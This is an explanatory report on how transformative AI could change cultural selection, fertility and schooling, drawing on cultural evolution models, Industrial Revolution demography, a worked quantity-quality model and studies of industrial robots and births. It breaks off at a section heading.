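# How advanced AI could change which human cultures grow, how many children people have, and which values last

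## How selection acts on cultures, and where advanced AI could change it

The question of which human cultures would grow if people's labour stopped mattering draws on both the economics of artificial intelligence (AI) and the study of cultural evolution, which uses models from population biology to explain why some customs and beliefs become common while others die out. So far every society has needed its people to farm, build, trade and fight, and that need has put some limit on how badly a culture can treat them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) notes that customs that harm the people who follow them tend to disappear when they undermine the communities that keep them going. If machines did most of the work, that limit might weaken. Pro-human values, which give weight to people's welfare and to their having a say in their future, could then become rare without anybody arguing against them.

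Transformative AI is AI able to do most of the work people now do for pay, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That is a high bar. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

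AI of this kind does not yet exist, so any claim about its effect on cultures is conditional. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of AI agents that already traded million-dollar assets and recommended actions to military commanders, though such groups were still fairly rare. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, from the proceedings of a September 2025 conference, reports that leading laboratories and researchers are converging on the prediction that AI could match or exceed human thinking in virtually every domain within a decade, but describes the prediction as uncertain. For now, the evidence has to come from partial parallels, such as the Industrial Revolution, when parents began to have fewer children, or oil-rich states whose income depends little on their citizens' work.

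### Variation, transmission and selection

Researchers in the field commonly define culture as social information that people pass on by teaching, learning and imitation, a definition close to the one in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016). Such information can evolve only if there is variation, transmission and selection. For example, families vary in the age at which they let a child have a phone, with some choosing nine and others fourteen. Transmission occurs when new parents take their rule from their own upbringing, friends or a school. If other parents admire the children of those who wait until fourteen, more of the next cohort will wait too. This is cultural selection, in which some norms, values and practices become more common because their carriers multiply, attract imitators or gain resources faster than other people do. In this literature, a norm is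 a standard of behaviour that a group shares and whose breach draws moral disapproval.

How a norm is passed on strongly affects whether it spreads or dies out. Vertical transmission runs from parents to children. Horizontal transmission, in the broad sense used here, runs between people who are not parent and child, and includes what many specialists call oblique transmission, in which the young learn from teachers and other unrelated adults. A parent reaches a handful of children, whereas a teacher or a celebrity can reach thousands, so Colleran expects new traits to spread fastest through horizontal channels. A norm that passes only from parent to child depends on how many children its carriers have, while one that passes between peers can spread even if its carriers have none.

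Selection also works at more than one level. Suppose that every family in a school agrees to wait until fourteen. If one family gives in early and gets a happy child and quiet evenings with little downside, its neighbours notice and the agreement weakens. But if schools where the agreement holds attract more families than schools where it has collapsed, the rule can still spread. This second process is called group selection, in which groups grow, shrink or merge into others because of norms that their members share. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* says that it requires more cultural variation between groups than within them, and that migrants who keep their old customs reduce that difference.

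AI already provides a case in which selection at the two levels could favor different behavior. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulated people who learn a skill by copying the best performer they can find. Each learner typically falls short of that performer by a copying error α, and learners' results vary with a spread of β. The simulation assumes that letting AI produce most of the output halves both α and β, while only taking suggestions from it cuts α by 20% and β by 5%.

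The conflict follows from the shape of the Gumbel distribution that Zhong and colleagues chose. A learner's average result is z − α + 0.58β, where α is error and β is spread, so people comparing themselves with their neighbours gain most from a large cut in error. But the next generation copies the best result in the group, and among N learners the expected best is z − α + β(ln N + 0.58). In a group of a thousand, ln N is about 7, so a loss of spread lowers the best result far more than a cut in error raises it. In the simulated runs, the groups that handed their work to AI led at first, but the groups that only consulted it overtook them after 18 generations. Consulting could win only where boundaries between groups were strong. When everyone mixed freely, handing the work over still drove out every other habit. Zhong and colleagues picked these percentages for illustration, so the result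 shows that the conflict is possible but not how common it is.

Researchers disagree about whether group selection has shaped human norms as much as its advocates believe. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts that people simply absorb their group's norms and then rise or fall with them. He reads the evidence as showing that individuals weigh norms, redesign them and bend them to their own interests where they can. If people choose their institutions with some foresight, they partly decide how their cultures respond to pressure from selection between groups, in the future as well as the past.

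### Three ways a culture gains ground

*Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) sorts the ways one cultural group replaces another into faster population growth, copying by neighbours, and direct competition for resources. For any culture, these correspond to births minus deaths, net converts, and resources or power per member.

AI could act on each of them. It could change births by altering what a child costs and what an education earns. It could also add digital minds (AIs or emulated brains that act as person-like agents) as new members, since software is easy to copy. It could change conversion because recommender systems and chatbots now help pass culture on, as *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes. It could change resources by making a culture's income depend on what its members own instead of what they earn.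 In *AI is Acceleration*, the economist Robin Hanson expects that once AIs can replace almost all human labour, human wages will fall to the AI subsistence wage, the bare cost of keeping an AI running, which he puts well below what a human needs to live.

Religion provides the best data for comparing how births and conversions change the size of cultural groups. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* compares religious groups by total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if today's birth rates at each age stayed the same. A rate of about 2.1 is enough to replace a population with low mortality. Pew also uses surveys from 117 countries and territories to count how many adults aged 18 to 54 have left or joined each group for every 100 who grew up in it. The last column below is this report's own calculation,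 which combines the other two.

| Group | Children per woman, 2010–15 | Net gain or loss per 100 who grew up in the group | Children per woman after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 3.1 | about 0 | 3.1 |
| Christians | 2.7 | −11.6 | 2.4 |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 1.7 | +16.7 | 2.0 |
| Buddhists | 1.6 | −9.8 | 1.4 |

Over the decade, Christians shrank as a share of the world's people and the unaffiliated grew, even though Christians had one more child per woman, because switching outweighed the difference in births. The last column suggests that this trend may not last, since even after switching, the unaffiliated replace themselves more slowly than Christians do. A person who leaves a church changes the count at once, while a difference in births takes decades to show. China's fertility, for example, dropped below replacement in the early 1990s, but its population began to shrink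 only about thirty years later. The calculation is rough. It ignores differences in mortality and age, and it assumes that people keep switching at the same rate, which AI might change.

Resources are harder to measure, partly because competition over them changes how people behave inside their own group. In a pilot experiment with Dutch students, Rebers and Koopmans gave each player two euros to keep or pay into a common account. In groups of six with no rival group, 38% paid in when the stakes were low and 36% when they were high. When two groups of six competed for a bonus, 70% paid in. Each condition had only about thirty people, and each player decided only once. Still, higher stakes alone made no visible difference, while competition with another group nearly doubled cooperation, which fits the idea that contests over resources favour groups whose members cooperate.

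### How fast a small difference adds up

Zhong and colleagues track their competing habits with the replicator equation, the standard tool for such problems. It sets the rate of change of a type's share equal to that share times the gap between the type's own success and the population's average. Where success means growth, and only two groups A and B are in play, the average cancels out and a simple rule remains. If A grows at a yearly rate gA and B at gB, then after t years the ratio of A to B has grown by a factor of

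e^((gA − gB)t)

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the rates counts. Both groups can be growing, or both shrinking, and the result is the same.

A group with 1% of the population that grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else would reach half the population in about 230 years. Its ratio to everyone else has to grow 99-fold, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by 0.02 is 230. With a gap of 20 points, it would take about 23 years, less than one human generation. (These are this report's own calculations, with growth rates chosen for illustration.) The slower growth is easy to overlook while it is happening, because after a century the group still has only about 7% of the population.

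Large families can produce a gap of 2 points. If women in one group raise four children who stay in the group, and women in another raise two, the first group doubles relative to the second every generation. With thirty-year generations, that is a gap of about 2.3 points a year. No human population has come near a gap of 20 points through births, but imitation can produce one. If people take up a habit at a rate proportional to the share of others who already have it, the same formula applies, with the rate of copying in place of the difference in births. Populations whose members can be duplicated like files could also reach a gap of 20 points.

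The rule assumes a constant gap, but gaps seldom stay the same for 230 years. Children leave the community they grew up in, rivals copy whatever made a group grow, and a group that was frugal and separate from its neighbors at 1% of the population may be neither at 30%. The formula is best used to convert a growth rate into the date that would follow if the gap stayed constant.

### Adaptive does not mean good

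Writers on cultural evolution call a trait adaptive when it tends to spread, whether or not it is good. Norms of kindness and of raiding one's neighbours can both be adaptive. The term is ambiguous because a trait can spread by one route while declining by another. Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness*, therefore separates selection for having more children from selection for having more learners, and warns that the two can lead to different outcomes.

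Acceptance of contraception is the standard example of a norm that can spread through learning even though the people who hold it have fewer children. *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control* (Denton, Kendal and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which couples who both accept contraception have fewer children, and couples with one accepting partner have half that reduction. Suppose the full reduction is 40%. While the norm is rare, almost everyone who accepts it has a partner who does not, so these couples have 20% fewer children than others, and the norm would die out if it passed only from parents to children. If people can also learn it from peers, and there is no pressure to conform, the model's equations imply that the norm spreads when the chance of adopting it after meeting someone who holds it exceeds 25%, the point at which learning offsets the lost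 births (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). This threshold rises if people tend to adopt the majority view, and falls again if widespread education makes them more willing to accept contraception.

Field evidence that peers matter this much is mixed. In *Evolutionary demography of age at last birth*, Mattison, Moya and colleagues (2018) cite research in Ethiopia in which a woman's schooling and the number of children she already had explained the uptake of contraception better than social transmission did. They also cite research in rural Poland in which social influence was important. Schooling may itself be a channel for social learning, as they point out, so the Ethiopian result does not settle how much peers matter.

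A norm of having few children may not last, even once it is common. Colleran reports a model by Kolk and colleagues in which children reliably inherit their parents' preference for large or small families. Small families spread for a while, and then the descendants of large ones take over. In a second version, children can differ from their parents and new ways of living that favour small families keep appearing, so low fertility persists. Which version is closer to reality depends on how well parents can pass on their preferences despite the other influences on their children.

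Hanson's view of the present contains the same ambiguity. He holds that most human culture was adaptive until a few centuries ago, thanks to great variety, strong selection and slow change, and that norms about love, parenting and government have since been changing into forms that will not last. He calls this cultural drift, meaning change in shared norms that selection no longer corrects. A reader's comment under the essay objects that pre-modern cultures were not adaptive, because they lost people to modern culture. Both can be right, since the reader counts converts, while Hanson's worry makes most sense over a longer span in which births and resources also count. Hanson expects selection to resume eventually, probably through large capitalist organisations, and sooner if AIs work for subsistence wages. The norms that survived would be adaptive by definition, but they might leave people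 little to live on. If wages fell as he forecasts, how much people had would depend on what they already owned or had insured.

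## The Industrial Revolution: why parents had fewer children and schooled them longer

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case in which new technology changed both how many children people had and how long they kept them at school. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) reports that fertility rose until 1871 in England and Wales and until 1875 in Germany, then began a long fall. In England, yearly births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell 29%, from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in 1901–10. Schooling rose over a longer period. People born in England and Wales in 1801–05 spent an average of 2.3 years at school, those born in 1852–56 spent 5.2, and those born around 1900 spent 9.1.

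Sweden has the world's oldest national system of birth and death records. Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, puts its total fertility rate at around 4.5 births per woman before a sustained decline began in 1880. The rate was about 4 in 1900, a little over 2 in 1950 and about 1.5 in 2000.

Factories and schools alone do not easily explain why births fell in France. The decline began around Paris in the late eighteenth century, earlier than in England, although France industrialised later.

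Birth rates fell faster in countries where the decline began later. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, date the fall in Great Britain's birth rate to 1884–1939 and Denmark's to 1886–1983. In countries where the fall began between 1960 and 1990 and has ended, it took about 35 years on average.

### Fewer children, more spent on each

The standard economic explanation goes back to Becker and Lewis (1973), in *On the Interaction between the Quantity and Quality of Children*. Economists use "quality" to mean what parents invest in a child, mainly schooling and health. A family's total spending on schooling is the number of children multiplied by the amount spent on each, so one more year of school for every child costs a family with six children twice as much as a family with three. An extra child also costs more if the parents plan to educate it for ten years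 instead of two. Because of this quantity-quality trade-off, parents who decide to school each child for longer have fewer children, which makes the schooling easier to afford.

Galor and Weil use the trade-off to explain the fall in births, so they also had to explain why parents began to want more schooling. Many economists pointed to rising incomes, but Galor and Weil point to the speed of technical change, an argument they take from Theodore Schultz's work on farming. Children can learn what they need by watching their parents when methods have stayed the same for generations. If methods keep changing, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and it becomes worth paying for schooling that helps children judge something new. Education then adds more to a person's human capital, meaning the skills, knowledge and health that make someone productive.

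The same account explains why births rose before they fell. Families close to subsistence used extra income to raise more children. In the United Kingdom, output grew by 1.1% a year in the 120 years after 1700 and population by 0.7%, so most of the growth went into feeding more people. In the model, a bigger population produces more new ideas, and progress eventually becomes fast enough that parents start paying for school. Educated children speed up progress further, which makes schooling more valuable. At first, the extra income raises births by more than the cost of schooling lowers them. Later, the cost of schooling has the larger effect and births fall.

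Galor and Weil assume that new technology mostly raises the demand for educated workers, at least while it is new, and they accept that technology which saved on skill in the long run would weaken the effect they describe. This assumption matters for AI because an AI that could do most paid work could probably also work out how to use the next machine, which a steam engine could not do. Fast change would then give parents little reason to pay for school.

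### A worked example

A simplified version of Galor and Weil's model shows how large the effect could be. Each adult has one unit of time and earns a wage w for whatever part of it goes to work. A child takes up a share a of that time whatever its education, plus b for every unit of schooling e. Schooling gives the child skill h(e). The adult chooses consumption c, the number of children n and schooling e to make this sum as large as possible:

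(1 − g) ln c + g ln(n h(e)), where c = w(1 − n(a + be))

The weight g measures how much the parent cares about the children's combined skill compared with the parent's own consumption. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives n(a + be) = g. Parents therefore spend a fixed share g of their time on children, and the number they have is

n = g / (a + be)

Substituting this back leaves only one choice that depends on e, which is to make ln h(e) − ln(a + be) as large as possible. Its derivative is zero when

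h′(e)(a + be) = b h(e)

In words, parents add schooling until one more unit raises a child's skill by the same percentage as it raises the child's cost.

Suppose a = b = 0.1, g = 0.15 and h(e) = (0.1 + e)^k, where the exponent k stands for the return to schooling. The condition above then becomes e = (k − 0.1)/(1 − k). The formula for the number of children is per adult, so a couple has twice that number.

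| Return to schooling, k | Schooling per child, e | Children per couple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 2.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 2.67 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3.00 |

The Industrial Revolution moved families up this table. If AI cut the return to schooling from 0.5 to 0.2, families would move back down. Schooling would fall by more than four-fifths, and each couple would have one more child. At a return of 0.1 or below, parents would buy no schooling, which corresponds to the threshold in Galor and Weil's history. The numbers are illustrative, but the direction of the change does not depend on them.

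Income that does not come from work pushes births up as well. Suppose each adult also receives v, from shares, rent or a government payment. Parents now spend a share g of their total potential income, w + v, on children, but an hour of child care still costs only the wage they give up. The number of children becomes

n = g(1 + v/w) / (a + be)

If v is a fifth of the wage, births rise by a fifth, from 1.67 to 2.00 per couple in the first row. A higher wage would not have this effect, because it raises parents' income and the earnings they lose by caring for children in the same proportion. *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice* (Hannusch and Yum, 2026) uses a baseline formula of the same form, but replaces v with a fixed amount of consumption that parents don't need wages to pay for.

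But children also need food and housing, which changes the result when wages collapse. If each child requires goods costing p as well as parents' time, then n = g(w + v)/(w(a + be) + p). With a wage of 1, other income of 0.2, goods costing 0.06 per child and schooling held at 0.8, couples have 1.5 children. If the wage falls to 0.1 and nothing replaces it, they have 1.15. If other income rises to 1 at the same time, they have 4.2. So the prediction of more births holds only if families receive something in place of their wages. Under Hanson's forecast, in which wages fall below what a human needs, people who own nothing would have fewer children or none.

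Because the model uses logarithms, the level of the children's future wages drops out, so it can't represent parents who would rather not bring a child into a world without jobs. It also leaves out what else people might do with free time. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Sumner imagines a world where robots do nearly all the work, and thinks births could become very rare or very common, since people might prefer the new entertainments or might make large families the centre of their lives.

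### Evidence on the trade-off

Twin births offer one test of whether having more children reduces each child's schooling, because they give parents an extra child they had not planned for. Black, Devereux and Salvanes (2005), in *The More the Merrier?*, used records covering the whole population of Norway. Children from larger families had less education, but the difference almost disappeared once they allowed for birth order or compared families that were larger because of twins. That counts against a strong trade-off, though one is less likely in Norway because the state pays for most schooling.

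The twin test is also less relevant to AI because it measures how an extra child affects schooling, not how a change in the value of schooling affects births. *Chronic Disease Burden and the Interaction of Education, Fertility, and Growth* (Bleakley and Lange, 2009) comes closer to measuring the second effect. It examines the campaign against hookworm in the American South around 1910. Hookworm is a parasite that left many children too tired to learn but rarely killed them, so treating it made time at school more productive without much change in how many children survived. In the areas that had suffered most, schooling rose and births fell. This is good evidence that the model's mechanism operates when the return to schooling rises. Nobody has an equally clean case of the return falling, and parents used to small families may not respond by having more children.

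The prediction about unearned income also has some support. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023), in *Fortunate Families?*, compared Swedish lottery players who won different amounts. Men who won more had more children and were more likely to marry. Winning more had no clear effect on births among women. If unearned income worked mainly by letting people afford time at home, women should have responded at least as strongly, so the result for men may have more to do with attracting a partner. Direct payments to parents have modest effects. Hannusch and Yum cite research on German child benefits in which births rose in the short run but completed family size rose less.

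### Schooling as competition for rank

Parents may also pay for schooling to put their child ahead of other children. The value of that schooling then depends on how much other parents buy. In Hannusch and Yum's simple model, parents judge their child's quality against a fraction χ of the average child's quality. If χ is zero, they care only about their own child's quality, and as χ rises they care more about how their child compares with others.

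If parents put a weight of 0.3 on the number of children and 0.1 on their quality, raising χ from 0 to 0.5 halves the number of children and quadruples the money spent on each. No child gets ahead, because every family makes the same change. A family that stopped the extra spending alone would fall behind, so they all keep spending, even though they might be better off if they could agree to stop.

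Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024), in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, built a much fuller model and fitted it to South Korea, where most children attend private lessons after school. In their model, fertility would be 28% higher if parents did not compare their children with others. The pattern is familiar across the region. Revista IDEES's *El descens mundial de la fecunditat* lists heavy spending on children's education and the expectation that women do most of the housework and care among the reasons many East Asian families cannot afford more than one child.

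This kind of competition could outlast the market value of what schools teach. In the simple model, the number of children and the spending on each don't depend on how much quality a unit of spending produces. That is partly a result of the formula chosen, but it also reflects how ranking works. If the top tenth of students get the prize, a family gains from moving up the ranking whether the examination tests programming or Latin verse. AI could even intensify the competition if it left a few well-paid posts but removed the ordinary good jobs that made losing bearable. Parents may also compete for their child to marry well or belong to the right social circle. Under these conditions, cheaper and better AI tutoring would raise everyone's performance without changing family size.

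### Other reasons for small families

Lower child mortality is the oldest rival explanation. If more children survive, parents need fewer births to reach the family size they want. Vogl concludes that falling mortality reduced births but not the number of surviving children. In Sweden in 1900, about 107 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday. With a fertility rate of about 4, that is roughly 0.4 infant deaths per woman. Fertility fell by 1.7 over the next fifty years, so lower infant mortality alone leaves most of the decline unexplained.

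Women's wages matter for birth rates because mothers have usually done most of the childcare. Vogl cites a study in which a rise in the world price of butter lowered births in Sweden. Women did most of the dairy work, so higher butter prices raised their wages and meant they lost more income by staying home. By the same reasoning, we would expect more births if AI lowered women's wages, provided that the household had other income.

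Most of the fall in births in Europe came before modern contraception was in wide use. Vogl also describes a randomised trial in rural Burkina Faso, where women had about five children each and free contraception alone had no effect on births. Programmes that also tried to persuade couples moderately reduced births in Bangladesh, Ghana and Malawi. Contraception seems to help people have the number of children they want, but how many they want explains more of the fall in births.

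The desire for smaller families can spread independently of economic change. In Britain, births fell sharply after an 1877 court case brought birth control into public discussion. They also fell among culturally British households in Canada, South Africa and the United States, which had quite different economies. In Brazil, television programmes showing small families hastened the decline in births as they reached new areas. The spread of new preferences also helps explain France's early decline. Vogl reports that births fell first in the parts of France that had become less religious, and in places where the Revolution forced families to change how they divided inheritances.

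Fernández-Villaverde and Guner studied how small families spread across countries. Income per person alone explained very little about when a country's births began to fall. Their model did far better once it included how many other countries' births had already begun to fall, and the strongest influence came from countries that were both nearby and close in language. This fits the horizontal transmission of norms, but it does not prove imitation, because neighbours may share schools and trade as well as ideas.

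Norms may now be changing faster than ever. Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* cites survey research from China in which the share of young women who wanted no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023. By the growth formula for two competing groups, the group wanting no children grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other, which no difference in births could produce. Some of these women will have children despite their answers. Still, *Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) also traces the largest part of a recent fall in intended births to fewer people believing that a man or woman needs children for a fulfilled life.

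### The fall in poorer countries

The recent fall in fertility does not follow the pattern that the quantity-quality explanation predicts. That explanation works best where schooling pays well, so fertility should fall most among people with the most to gain from schooling. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) finds the recent fall concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. It also estimates that humanity as a whole is probably already below replacement fertility. The paper separates fertility since 1950 in 236 countries and territories into a common trend and trends specific to each place. The common trend peaked in 1978. Fertility is now falling because of the place-specific trends, of which 219 point down and none is levelling off.

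They argue that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern. In their view, smartphones speed up the change more than they cause it, and higher house prices make owners richer and renters poorer. They conjecture instead that the cause is modernity itself. Life built around large organisations and formal credentials, they suggest, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, and it changes women's position outside the home faster than men's inside it. The economist Claudia Goldin has a related explanation for the countries with the lowest fertility: they grew rich so quickly that beliefs and traditions lagged behind, which caused conflict between men and women and between generations.

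The conjecture is so broad that it is hard to test. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) suggests that the 1978 peak still points to birth control, which acted with a delay because real access is harder than it looks. There is also evidence against the half of the conjecture about childlessness, at least for older women. *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline* (Onofri, Berniell and colleagues, 2026) compared women born in the mid-1950s with women born in the mid-1970s and found that completed families shrank mainly because mothers had fewer children, rather than because more women had none.

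Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also make an argument that does not depend on the conjecture. Children come in whole numbers, so fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman if half of women have one fewer child, and no price or wage pushes births back towards 2.1 when they fall below it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound at most, with East Asia staying near 1 and only very religious societies holding at about 1.8, though they add that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could alter this. Their findings suggest that, in the worked example above, AI might lower the return to schooling without raising births much, if it was credentials, norms and the organisation of working life that kept families small.

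### Which families selection favoured

*Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (Galor and Moav, 2002) adds that the mix of families may have changed, as well as how families responded to prices and to each other. In its model, one type of family cares more about the quality of its children and the other cares more about their number, and children inherit their parents' type.

Before industrialisation, most people lived close to subsistence, and income limited how many children a couple could raise. Children whose families invested in them earned more as adults and could afford to raise more children of their own. Selection therefore favoured families that invested, and their growing share of the population helped to speed up technical progress. Once incomes were well above subsistence, income no longer limited family size. The families that cared most about investing in each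 child now chose to have fewer children than others, so their share of the population began to fall.

The inheritance in this argument can be cultural as well as genetic. Devpolicy's *Explaining growth from the dawn of humanity* (2022), a review of a later book by Galor, describes the spread of values such as respect for education and concern for the future. Evidence for the first half of the claim is indirect. *Human Genealogy Reveals a Selective Advantage to Moderate Fecundity* (Galor and Klemp, 2019) used family trees from Quebec between 1608 and 1800. It found that very fertile couples had the most children, but moderately fertile ones had the most descendants after several generations. This would be expected if children in smaller families did better, but it does not show that schooling was the reason.

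*Selection against Variants in the Genome Associated with Educational Attainment* (Kong et al., 2017) used a polygenic score to study fertility in Iceland. The score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case years of education. Icelanders with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, even compared with people who had the same amount of schooling. Across 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

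That change is very small, only 0.08 standard deviations over eighty years. Someone with an average score in the 1910 cohort would be at about the 53rd percentile in the 1990 cohort. Kong and colleagues note that their score captures only part of the genetic influence, and that the full genetic influence could be falling two or three times as fast. Even so, people spent far longer at school in 1990 than in 1910, which shows that changes in institutions and incentives can easily outweigh selection on genes over a few generations.

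The worked example suggests that if AI lowered the return to schooling, selection against families that value it would weaken. Suppose a second type of family cares half as much about its children's skill, which has the same effect as halving k. When the return to schooling is 0.5, the first type has 1.67 children per couple and the second has 2.5, so the second grows relative to the first by a factor of 1.5 every generation. When the return is 0.2, they have 2.67 and 3 children, and the factor falls to 1.125, because families that value schooling have less reason to act differently from everyone else. If AI instead pushed most people back to subsistence, income would again limit family size, but the families with the most surviving children would be those that had kept their property, whether or not they had educated anyone.

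### Whether AI has changed the return to education so far

The clearest early signs concern young people's jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in an August 2026 update of their work on AI and employment, find no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The return to education compares the lifetime earnings of people with more and less schooling, so this figure doesn't measure it. The exposed occupations include customer service, which often needs no degree, and software development, which usually does. A loss of first jobs would lower the return for graduates if it lasted, but would matter much less if they caught up by thirty.

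Graduate pay is closer to the quantity in the model, but changes in it are hard to interpret. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) found that the wage gap between American college graduates and workers with only a high-school education grew quickly after 1980 and much more slowly after 2000. A flat or falling gap today could therefore continue a trend that began before chatbots.

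Parents also have to guess much further ahead than these data reach. A child born in 2026 will turn 22 in 2048, so family size depends on the return on schooling that parents expect at that point. If they came to expect a low return, the first sign would probably be lower spending on tutoring and degrees for children already at school, since families can change that within a year. A change in births would take longer to show, and demographers would have to separate it from a decline that began long before AI.

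## Industrial robots and births since the 1990s

Economists who study industrial robots have already had to separate the machines' effect on births from a much older decline in births. An industrial robot is a programmable machine that welds, paints, assembles or packs without a human operator. Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz (2023), in *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries*, report that the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in the European Union tripled between the mid-1990s and 2019, when it reached 114. Robots are the best-measured case of machines replacing workers, because the International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade body, surveys every year how many robots each industry buys in each country.

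### How researchers measure exposure to robots

The federation's counts are national, so researchers have to estimate each region's exposure to robots. They use a formula from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. For each industry, they multiply the share of the region's workers it employed before robots spread by the industry's national number of robots per thousand workers, then add up the results. Suppose car plants have 50 robots per thousand workers and other industries have none. A region where a fifth of workers made cars would have an exposure of 10 robots per thousand workers, and one where a fiftieth did would have an exposure of 1.

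Comparing births in these two regions could still mislead. Firms buy more robots when business is good, and people also tend to have more children in good times, so a boom could hide any negative effect of robots on births. Researchers therefore use robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, meaning something that predicts how many robots a region adopts but should have no other connection with its births. If car makers in Denmark, Italy and Sweden all install more robots, it is probably because robots have improved, and a local boom in Michigan can't be the cause. Researchers use European adoption to predict each American region's exposure to robots, then compare births with the predicted exposure. The method fails if the industries that adopted robots also changed family life in some other way, for example by losing jobs to Chinese imports.

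### Marriage and births in the United States

Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, applied this method to 741 American commuting zones, which are local labour markets, from 2005 to 2016. They used robot adoption in nine European countries as the instrument. The table gives their estimates for an extra 1.9 robots per thousand workers, which is one standard deviation of exposure.

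| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Men's income | −5.8% |
| Women's income | −1.6% (not statistically significant) |
| Share of people married | −1% (not statistically significant) |
| Share of people divorced | +9% |
| Share of people cohabiting | +10% |
| Births to married women | −12% |
| Births to unmarried women | +15% |
| All births | 0 |

For every hundred women aged 16 to 50, this means about 0.4 fewer births a year within marriage and 0.3 more outside it. The estimated change in total births is zero, with a margin of error of about 7% in either direction.

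Changes in who was married do not explain the whole shift, because the birth rate also fell among married women and rose among unmarried women. The fall was mostly among married women over 30. The rise was larger among unmarried women under 30, and most of it came from women who were not living with a partner. Some of the change seems to have been permanent. Among women aged 45 and over, married women had 3.7% fewer children and unmarried women had 21% more, although the data did not record earlier marriages.

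Robots did not reduce overall employment in these years. The share of people with a job rose by 3.4 percentage points, probably because higher productivity created service jobs that paid less than the factory jobs they replaced. The changes in family life therefore happened as men's pay fell, but without mass unemployment.

Anelli and colleagues consider two explanations. In Gary Becker's theory, couples gain from marriage when one partner specialises in paid work and the other in the home, so the gain shrinks as women's pay approaches men's. The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued that men without good jobs become less attractive as husbands, whatever women earn. Robots reduced men's pay in absolute terms and relative to women's, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

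Social norms also affect how marriage and births respond to a change in pay. Anelli and colleagues cite research on the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s, when marriage and births within marriage both rose. When the more recent fracking boom raised the pay of less-skilled men, births rose but marriage did not. Anelli and colleagues suggest that social norms had changed between the two booms.

The study's results held up when it left out electronics, the industry with the most influence on the estimates, and when it allowed for Chinese imports. Marriage and births in the zones more exposed to robots were not already changing in the same way during the 1980s, so an older trend is less likely to explain the results.

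### Smaller and less consistent effects in Europe

Matysiak and colleagues applied the same measure of exposure to 135 regions of Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom. Their data run from 1997 to 2017 for the western countries and from 2007 to 2017 for Czechia and Poland. The effects were small. The total fertility rate changed significantly only in Italy, where each extra robot per 10,000 workers lowered it by 0.00118 children per woman. An increase as large as the one in the American table would lower Italy's rate by about 0.02, or less than 2%.

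The fall in Italy was mainly among women aged 25 to 29. Births fell slightly after age 35 in Germany but rose slightly among women aged 40 to 44 in the United Kingdom and 35 to 39 in Czechia and Poland. France showed no clear effect. Some of these results, including the Italian total, are significant only at the 10% level. The main analysis has 35 estimates, so three or four would reach that level by chance.

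National averages hide differences between regions. In Germany, robots lowered fertility in regions where few people had higher education, but the estimates imply no effect where about a third of people had it. Births also fell more in German and British regions that had relied heavily on manufacturing. Czechia and Poland may have fared better because their lower wages give firms less reason to replace workers with robots.

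The European evidence only partly fits the American explanation about men's pay. If men's lost earnings were the main cause, births should have fallen most where men dominated manufacturing. This happened in the United Kingdom, but in Germany, France and Italy births fell more where women had held a larger share of manufacturing jobs. Matysiak and colleagues suggest that these women may have moved quickly into insecure service jobs.

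The results also depend on how researchers set up the comparison. An earlier poster by Matysiak, Bellani and colleagues (2021), *Robot Production and Human Reproduction*, covered 247 regions in 18 EU countries and the United Kingdom. It reported a positive effect in German-speaking countries and a negative one in Central and Eastern Europe, roughly the reverse of the later paper. One weakness of the later paper is its use of filled-in values for missing employment data, which tends to push estimates towards zero. Even so, its conclusion that robots were not the main cause of falling births after the 2008 financial crisis seems reasonable.

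Some of the measured effect may come from delay, because the total fertility rate falls when women postpone births, even if they eventually have as many children. In *Industrial Robots and Fertility Timing in Europe*, Costanzo (2021) models a child as an investment that people can put off. In the model, automation makes waiting more attractive to people with medium education and less attractive to those with the most or least. In simulations from a later paper, *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing*, changes in timing also affect how many people with medium or high education remain childless, but have almost no effect among the least educated.

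### Four ways AI could affect births

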